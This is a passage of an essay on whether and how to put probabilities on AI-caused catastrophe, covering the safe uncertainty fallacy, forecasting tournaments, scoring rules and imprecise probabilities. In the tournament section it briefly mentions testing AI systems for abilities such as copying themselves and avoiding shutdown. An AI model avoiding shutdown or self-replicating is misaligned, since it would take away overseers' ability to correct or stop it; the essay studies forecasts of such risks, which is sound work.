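A reader of the essay raised a harder case in the comments. Perhaps nobody has ever thrown a symmetrical die with 1,500 faces, yet a simple model gives each face a 1 in 1,500 chance. Another reader replied that such a die might roll like a sphere, so the figure could be wrong in practice, and the first asked whether he had a better guess. Unless the second reader can say which faces are more likely, his doubt is no reason to raise or lower the figure, though it may be a reason to bet less on it. AI forecasts have no such symmetry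 to start from, so a best guess about AI is much easier to dispute.

These objections are about how useful the analyst's credence is to other people, not whether she has one. On the betting account, she has a credence as soon as she can name a fair price for a bet, and even Cosmos Institute accepts that p(doom) measures a person's degree of belief.

### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

People who refuse to put a number on a risk often then act as if the risk were zero. Alexander named this the *safe uncertainty fallacy* in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it.

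He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen. In an essay also published as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen argued that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea what it would bring, and that nobody can predict AI's long-term effects either. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also warned that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent changed world, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

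Cowen favored going ahead with AI, but he did not conclude that it is safe. He supported work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it. He thought that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so things could not stay as they were, and that taking up AI would at least bring some benefits, including help with other existential risks. Alexander quotes none of this, and his two-line version of the argument is unfair to it.

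Still, the comparison needs probabilities. If going ahead carried a 20% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, and holding back carried a 1% chance of something as bad, the benefits Cowen lists would hardly justify going ahead. Alexander's complaint is right to the extent that Cowen has to believe the first probability is fairly low or the second fairly high, although he says nobody can foresee these futures.

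Alexander also tries to construct better arguments for Cowen, and tests them on the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. One argument is that the risk may be low because few things have ever threatened to kill everybody. Alexander replies that there is no base rate for starships, and that people can choose whichever base rate they like for AI. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to wipe out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that about a dozen times a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human ancestor and, by his account, wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. He reports that LessWrong users call this "reference class tennis".

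A long list of other possibilities doesn't show that the aliens are unlikely to kill us all, because the entries needn't be equally likely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists a hundred possibilities, including that the aliens kill us all, and gives each the same probability, the risk comes out at 1%. Adding another hundred would halve it, however narrowly the new entries were described.

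The remaining option is to treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this to the start of the Covid pandemic, when, by his account, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence against it either.

### Why "we don't know, so 50%" fails

Alexander's rule for complete ignorance gives a 50% probability that "bloxors" are "greeblic" (he made up both words). The answer from this seemingly modest rule depends on how someone lists the outcomes, so the analyst could apply it to her question in several ways.

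| Outcomes, each with an equal share | Probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 |
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe, with AI more capable than people; no catastrophe, without such AI | 1/3 |
| Catastrophe that somebody intended; catastrophe that nobody intended; no catastrophe | 2/3 |

Each list covers every possibility exactly once, and she knows the same amount in every row, but the probability of the same event is 33%, 50% or 67% depending on the list. Grossi met the same problem when he counted methods of oversight separately. The starship trick uses the same reasoning with a longer list, so someone who rejects a 1% chance derived from a list of a hundred should also reject a 50% chance derived from a list of two.

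Averaging models does not avoid the problem. The analyst's 11% is the equally weighted average of a model that gives 2% and a model that gives 20%. She could split the pessimistic model into two versions, one where oversight fails because AI systems deceive people and another where it fails because the systems act too quickly. If each version still gives 20%, equal weights produce (2 + 20 + 20) / 3, or 14%.

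The rule also leads to strong claims about groups. A participant in a forum discussion, *Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024*, imagined 100 bloxors, each with a 50% chance of being greeblic. If the chances are independent, the probability that 70 or more are greeblic is only about 0.004%, which is a very confident estimate for someone who knows nothing about bloxors. Another participant suggested treating the proportion of greeblic bloxors as unknown. If every proportion is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance, but each possible count from 0 to 100 has a probability of 1 in 101. This removes the false confidence by adding an assumption about proportions, but someone who knows nothing about bloxors has no reason to prefer that assumption to others.

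According to the forum, Alexander answered such objections by applying the 50% rule only to elementary statements, not to combinations of them. The first participant asked how anyone could tell that a statement is elementary without knowing what its words mean, and there seems to be no good answer. Alexander does not stop at 50% for AI. He says that people who find that figure absurd must know something, for example that most technologies do not destroy the world. That is sensible, but the estimate then comes entirely from that knowledge and not from the 50% rule.

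### What a published number tells people

A forecaster who has a credence need not announce it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) declined to put probabilities on the year AGI would arrive because he feared that they would be "stupider than my intuitions", but he admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution over the years.

The argument for publishing a number is that it reveals disagreements that words hide. A space scientist might say that people are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050, even though she could imagine reaching Pluto with great luck, while reaching Andromeda would require new physics. Alexander also points out that space agencies may want to act differently if the chance of a Mars landing is 5% than if it is 25%, and "unlikely" could describe both.

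A Metaculus employee made a similar case in a 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, using an example of two people who disagree about AI. The first puts the existential risk at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The second puts the existential risk at 10% and the chance of such an attack at 80%. If the attack happens, the first person's estimate of existential risk rises to one in a thousand, while the second's rises only to 10.2% because they already thought the attack was likely.

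The first person's figures are inconsistent. If she gave the attack a 1% chance, and would put the risk at one in a thousand after it, then her original estimate should have been at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. That is ten times the one in a million she gave. Her mistake helps the case for numbers, because nobody could have caught it if she had said only that she was hardly worried before the attack and fairly worried after it.

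The same employee also values seeing how forecasts change over time. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February. But that question had an answer within eleven weeks of being posted, and a steady rise in p(doom) could come from new evidence or just from a change of mood among forecasters.

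Narayanan and Kapoor think that published numbers mislead. People are used to probabilities that come from a sound method, so they give a guess undeserved credit when it is stated as a number instead of in words. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a number can leave an opinion unclear. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

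Alexander replies that a probability isn't meant to show how much the forecaster knows. He would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin he suspects is biased without knowing which way. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask.

That may be enough for a friend who has to bet once, but not for someone who can wait and learn more. One of the forum's participants illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Suppose two observers estimate the chance of heads with a standard rule, dividing the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two. The first has seen one toss, which landed heads, and the second has seen 65 heads in 97 tosses, so both estimates are two-thirds. If the next toss lands tails, her estimate falls to 50% and his to 66%. A gambler who had time to watch a few more tosses before betting would therefore have wanted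 to know which observer's estimate he was using.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their method and evidence along with the number. They do not want forecasters to stop publishing, but they think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect and average researchers' numbers.

### Acting on the number

Their objection to using these probabilities in policy is about legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability to the people whose freedom it limits. If it bans the release of models that anyone can download and modify, for example, it owes an explanation to the companies and users who benefit from them. That explanation has to come from the forecasters,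 who have none that would persuade a sceptic, so the government is not entitled to impose the restriction on the strength of their number.

The best reply is that people exposed to the danger are burdened too, because they cannot opt out if a company builds a system that might kill them. They can ask the government to justify a low probability as reasonably as the company can ask it to justify a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not show that the risk is small, so a government that leaves the company alone still has to justify that decision.

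A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked more bluntly whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this, though they left their argument for it to a later essay. They also want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted policies that would also do good if the risk were high. The Metaculus employee asked two questions that need numerical answers: what range they had in mind, and how much restrictions would raise the risk.

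Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, so they examine reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not reasons why they might underestimate it. Cowen agrees. According to the description of his podcast conversation in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power in response to a risk that is far from certain.

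Price, responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* against talking about an AI doomsday, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An AI catastrophe would be about as disastrous as anything could be, so even a rough and fairly low probability is enough to take it seriously, and those who would dismiss it need an exceptionally strong case.

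Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned against launching. They had no large statistical trials to cite, and their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The example is weaker because Price picked a warning that came true, and a fair test would also count the launches that went well after engineers had warned against them. He also admits that the *Challenger* engineers knew the part they were worried about, while the experts on AI disagree with one another.

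Both sides accept that the burden of proof should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Price gives two examples. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI policy like a trial, because the state would be taking away somebody's freedom, while Price treats AI risk like chest pain. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since weak evidence can justify ordering tests without justifying surgery. Similarly, Price's argument supports research and public attention, but it does not by itself justify a ban.

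A principle that demands less probability as the harm grows might also justify acting on any alarming claim. The $1 billion measure was worth buying above a probability of 1% because it prevented a loss of $100 billion. If somebody says the loss would be $1 quadrillion, the threshold falls to one in a million. They can make it as low as they like by counting all the people who might ever live. This is known as *Pascal's mugging*, after Pascal's argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Price responds that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities worthless, so his response will not persuade them. The principle also applies to the remedy. If slowing AI might leave humanity exposed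 to some other catastrophe, as Cowen suggests, that possibility also deserves attention even if its probability is low.

As a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. The risk of a single flight is not easily compared with the risk over the whole future of a technology, but even the analyst's lower figure of 2% is 200,000 times higher. She can therefore recommend research into the danger without deciding between her models. She would have to choose how to weight them, however, if a government asked her whether to halt development of the most capable systems, and a halt were justified only if the probability was above 10%. Her estimate is 11% if she weights the models equally, which would justify a halt, but only 3.8% if she puts nine-tenths of the weight on the optimistic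 model. The companies that would have to stop could fairly ask why she chose one set of weights over the other, and she has no data to support her choice.

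## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

The analyst has no data for weighting her two models, but she can look at how other people answer similar questions. The most elaborate exercise so far is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were 89 experts in AI and other fields related to existential risk, and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusual accuracy on questions about the next two years or so.

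Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore paid bonuses for writing arguments that persuaded others and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, both of which they could measure immediately.

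### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts, debated them and revised them. These are their median probabilities that AI will cause human extinction:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median for 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' median, but people within each group disagreed even more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, a 48-fold difference. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero.

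Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This pattern may be partly justified, since AI could make the other dangers worse. The answers may also partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on existential risk. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Only about 30 people answered as AI experts, so their 3% estimate is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

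Few participants changed their minds during four months of paid argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. The result is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

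Participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates themselves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) recounts that the best fifth of superforecasters at this task put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments better. But most participants gave low figures, and people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with a low estimate could have predicted the others well without understanding their arguments.

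### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

Some participants blamed the format for the lack of movement in forecasts. They had argued in comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Institute tried a smaller group with more direct contact in April and May 2023. The Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

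At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worrier gave 25%. This 250-fold gap may partly reflect how each side turns missing evidence into a number. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their change to the arguments. The Institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not show how much people in general disagree. Existential catastrophe is also a broader category than extinction, which the tournament asked about.

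Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worrier 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worriers' median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worriers 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

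The sceptics and the worriers started from different reference classes. The sceptics observed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Astral Codex Ten's phrase "reference class tennis" describes this disagreement well.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the Institute calculated that the answer to one of its best cruxes would, on average, close the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier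 by only 1.2 points. Near-term evidence is therefore a weak test of these two views, much as one would expect from the argument about evidential screening.

The Institute suggests that no single question is likely to do much better, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. That does not quite follow, because two people might disagree only about whether AI would learn to avoid shutdown and agree about the danger if it did. Learning the answer would then bring them into agreement. These participants, however, disagreed mainly about matters that nobody can settle by 2030.

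### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Institute graded the forecasts on those questions. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
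|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Those underestimates don't establish that the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is also too low. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. A sceptic could also expect powerful AI sooner without changing their view of what happens after it arrives.

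The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

The Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, a modest link could have gone undetected. More questions will have answers in 2030.

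Skill mattered on the short-run questions. Members of the educated public scored at about the level of the bottom 3% of participants. However, individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited the formulas.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than the trend formula. A median removes mistakes that point in different directions, but not a mistake that most people share, such as underestimating AI progress. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that combining forecasts of extinction from AI makes them more accurate.

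### How the question changes the answer

The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed respondents examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to fill in the *X* in "a 1-in-*X* chance". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

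The Institute changed both the format and the examples, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed. Examples of very rare events may have drawn people towards tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale may draw them towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. The format probably matters by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "a 5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20 people". If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than "0.1%", somebody who wants to say "very unlikely" will give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format than as a percentage.

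Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had earlier found a median of around 15% among Americans for the same event, although the most common answer was about 1%. The three medians from the American public are therefore around 15%, 2% and 0.000003%. Averaging them would not give a better estimate. Most of these people had probably never assigned a probability to AI extinction before they were asked.

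According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post by the Institute, people usually treat a very unlikely event as if its chance were zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Asking people for the probability of such an event could therefore raise their estimates.

Nobody tested the two formats on the tournament's participants. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the effect on the public would change the published medians a great deal. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply by giving matched groups of experts the same examples in different formats.

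Specialists have also given inconsistent answers about dates. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Perhaps thinking about whole jobs brings more obstacles to mind. Critics have also worried that the researchers who reply to these surveys differ from those who ignore them.

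Questions about AGI need a way to decide whether it has arrived. The tournament used a single judge, asking participants to estimate the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. In a later panel, with results published in June 2026, the Institute instead asked for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

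A person who held both of the experts' figures would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (half of 80%), so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their view. Asking whether a majority of panellists will say AGI exists gives the question a definite answer, but the forecaster must then predict how panellists will apply the term "AGI" as well as what machines will do.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

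A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading probability forecasts against the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability *q*. Her *Brier score* is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. Her *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so higher (closer to zero) is better. If she gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, her Brier score is 0.49 and her log score is −1.20. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.09 and −0.36.

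Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her real credence. If that credence is *p* and she reports *q*, she expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The formula also shows that exaggerating a rare risk barely worsens her expected Brier score. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and she says 1%, her forecast is 10,000 times too high, but her expected score is only about 0.0001 worse.

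Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. Each forecasts a separate set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of beating G on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

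The forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one question in a hundred. On those questions, F's expected log score is better by about 0.0025, so her average advantage over all questions is 0.000025. The score on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so after *N* questions each, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.7/√*N*. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, her advantage must be about 1.64 times that standard deviation, which requires an *N* of about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is lower because they kept only the powers of 1% and dropped the constants, which is reasonable for a rough argument.

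Most of that luck comes from giving F and G different events. In a real tournament they would answer the same questions. They would give the same number on 99 of every 100, so their scores could differ only on the remaining one.

| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F is ahead | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same questions for both | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
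| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

(These figures keep the constants and treat the luck as following a bell curve, so they are still rough. Dropping the constants would reduce the 110,000 to 10,000.)

Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. Asking a thousand questions about rare events would be a lot of work but is feasible, and large exaggerations show up sooner. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If 1% were right, the probability that none would happen is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions would therefore probably be enough to expose a forecaster who gave 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance.

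Underestimating a rare risk can hurt a forecaster's score much more than overestimating it. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind should therefore choose the higher end. They add, more accurately, in a footnote that these rules reward reporting the mean of the range. If an analyst gives equal weight to two models, one estimating 2% and the other 20%, her best report is 11%, not 20%. The mean can still be far above the value she thinks most likely. If she were 90% sure that a risk was one in a million and 10% sure that it was 1%, she should report about 0.1%, which is a thousand times one in a million.

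### What a track record can vouch for

A forecaster's good record is evidence of skill on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. His election record is not a good reason to believe him. A record on hundreds of rare events, such as bank failures or dam collapses, would be more relevant to AI catastrophe because it would show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance, though not whether the forecaster understands AI.

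A forecaster who correctly expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad deserves more trust about next year's benchmarks. But a good record of predicting AI progress would not show whether the sceptics or the worriers in the Institute's follow-up were right about the danger, because both groups already agreed that very capable AI would probably come this century.

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so they can be scored without a long wait for outcomes. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. It relies on two assumptions, that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for human extinction from AI, because there is so little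 evidence. They also point out that anyone entering another tournament can now look up the medians from 2022 and adjust them slightly. Forecasts could then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

Even if the century passes without a catastrophe, which would answer the analyst's question, she will have learned little about which of her models is better. The 2% model gives that outcome a probability of 98%, and the 20% model gives it 80%. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2, so someone who began with equal credence in the two models would end the century 55% sure of the 2% model.

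## Giving a range of probabilities

The analyst has no data for weighting her two models, so she could leave them unweighted and report a probability of 2% to 20%. This seems more honest than reporting 11%, which depends on weights she can't defend. But people use the same range to mean different things, and anyone who has to act on one needs a rule for turning it into a decision. Several rules exist, and they sometimes lead to different decisions.

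### Sets of probabilities

The formal version of this idea replaces the single credence with a *set of probabilities*, which contains every probability that a person's evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a definite credence about everything, but the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. A claim's *lower probability* is the smallest value that any member gives it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. If the analyst allows every possible weighting of her models, the catastrophe has a lower probability of 2% and an upper probability of 20%. Each member's probabilities for catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%, so the range for no catastrophe is 80% to 98%.

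The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote an influential 1991 book on the subject, treated the two ends of the range as prices. The analyst would pay up to 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the catastrophe happens, and would sell one for 20 cents or more. At prices in between, she would do neither. Someone with a single credence can't abstain like this, because she will find at least one side of any bet acceptable.

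The full set of probability distributions contains information that the ends of each range leave out. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so is the probability of yellow, but the two add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set. Someone who saw only the two ranges might think that black and yellow could both be unlikely.

Exact probabilities can also produce a range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that developers will build a system capable of causing a catastrophe and a 70% chance that human oversight will fail, but doesn't know how the two events are related. The probability that both happen is at most 60%. It is at least 30%, because 60% and 70% add up to 130%, so the events must overlap by at least 30 percentage points. Multiplying the two probabilities to get 42% would assume that the events are independent.

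Ranges can show a difference in evidence that a single credence hides. The range for a coin that has landed heads in about half of many tosses is close to 50%, while the range for an untested coin may run from 0 to 100%. A range can also be wide when there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses have studied a coin at length and one reports a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails.

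### What "2% to 20%" can mean

A speaker who gives this range could have at least five things in mind.

| Meaning | What the speaker is claiming | What would narrow the range |
|---|---|---|
| Values the evidence leaves open | Credences outside the range are unreasonable | Evidence against some of the values |
| Outputs of different models | The lowest model gives 2% and the highest 20% | A reason to drop one of the models |
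| Spread among experts | The experts' answers run from 2% to 20% | Agreement among the experts |
| Expected revision | Her credence will probably stay within the range for some stated time | A shorter period, or less news on the way |
| Unknown frequency | The event happens in some share of cases between 2% and 20% | Counting more cases |

The analyst's two numbers are the outputs of models. If a minister takes them for the limits of what the evidence allows, he will think 30% unreasonable, although the analyst might easily have built another model that gave 30%. If he takes them for a 90% confidence interval, he may conclude that there is only a one-in-twenty chance of the right figure being above 20%, which the analyst has not claimed.

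Each AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament may have had a definite credence, so the wide spread among their answers doesn't show how uncertain any of them was.

What a range means can also affect whether a government should wait before acting. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 11%, and an experiment next year will show which of two models is right. She expects to end up at 2% or 20%, so the government might sensibly delay an expensive decision until then. If the range of 2% to 20% instead reflected a long-standing disagreement among experts, the government might learn nothing by waiting a year. If the range described an unknown frequency, the government could at least count cases, but the analyst's question is about a single century and has no frequency to discover.

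A person may also give a range as a rough report of a definite credence that she has not yet worked out. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on separating this from a judgement that stays indefinite however carefully she examines it. Ellsberg's players are an example of the second. If they had merely failed to work out their credences, some set of exact numbers would explain their choices, but no such set exists.

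### From a range to a decision

Suppose a policy costs 5 units and would certainly prevent the catastrophe, which would cost 100 units. The policy reduces expected loss if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, and the analyst's range includes values on both sides of that threshold. The table gives the expected loss under each of her models. An option's *regret* is its expected loss minus that of the better option under the same model.

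| | Loss if the probability is 2% | Loss if it is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 20 | 15 |

The most permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. Here it allows both options, so it doesn't help the government choose between them.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a stricter rule in 1989, under which a decision maker chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Adopting the policy loses at most 5 and doing nothing loses up to 20, so the decision maker adopts the policy.

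Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option with the smaller maximum regret. If the government adopts the policy and the risk is only 2%, it has spent 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2, a regret of 3. If it does nothing and the risk is 20%, it has an expected loss of 20 that it could have avoided by spending 5, a regret of 15. This rule also recommends the policy.

A compromise is to take a weighted average of each option's best and worst cases. If the worst case has weight *w*, doing nothing has a value of −20*w* − 2(1 − *w*), or −2 − 18*w*. The policy has a value of −5 in either case, so the government should adopt it if *w* is above 1/6.

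The policy is the better choice under all three stricter rules because it is cheap, though under the compromise rule this holds only if *w* is large enough. The government would adopt the policy at any cost below 20 under the worst-case rule, but only at a cost below 11 under minimax regret, so the two rules would give different answers if the policy cost 15. With a range, the government therefore still has a difficult choice, because it has to pick a rule instead of a probability, and it may be tempted to pick the rule that gives the answer it wants.

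In this example, putting weight *w* on the worst case is equivalent to putting weight *w* on the pessimistic model. A *w* of 1/6 corresponds to a probability of 5%, and a *w* of 1/2 to 11%. Someone who says she cannot weight the models, but gives the best and worst cases equal weight, is acting here as if her credence were 11%. The equivalence does not hold in general, because which model gives the worst case depends on the option. Someone who follows the worst-case rule acts as if the probability were 2% when buying a ticket that pays after a catastrophe, and as if it were 20% when buying one that pays if there is no catastrophe.

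### Why not plan for the worst case?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, rejected the worst-case rule in 2014. The rule is hard to defend in general because it treats the choice as if an opponent would set the probability after seeing the decision, and no such opponent exists. If the policy cost 19, the rule would still recommend it, even though the policy would save only 1 under the pessimistic model and waste 17 under the optimistic one.

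The recommendation also depends heavily on which dangers the analyst includes. Suppose the policy might itself provoke another disaster costing 100, with a probability between 0 and 25%. The expected loss from adopting it could now be as high as 30 (5 + 25), while the expected loss from doing nothing is still at most 20. The recommendation under the worst-case rule therefore changes to doing nothing, even if hardly anyone finds the 25% plausible.

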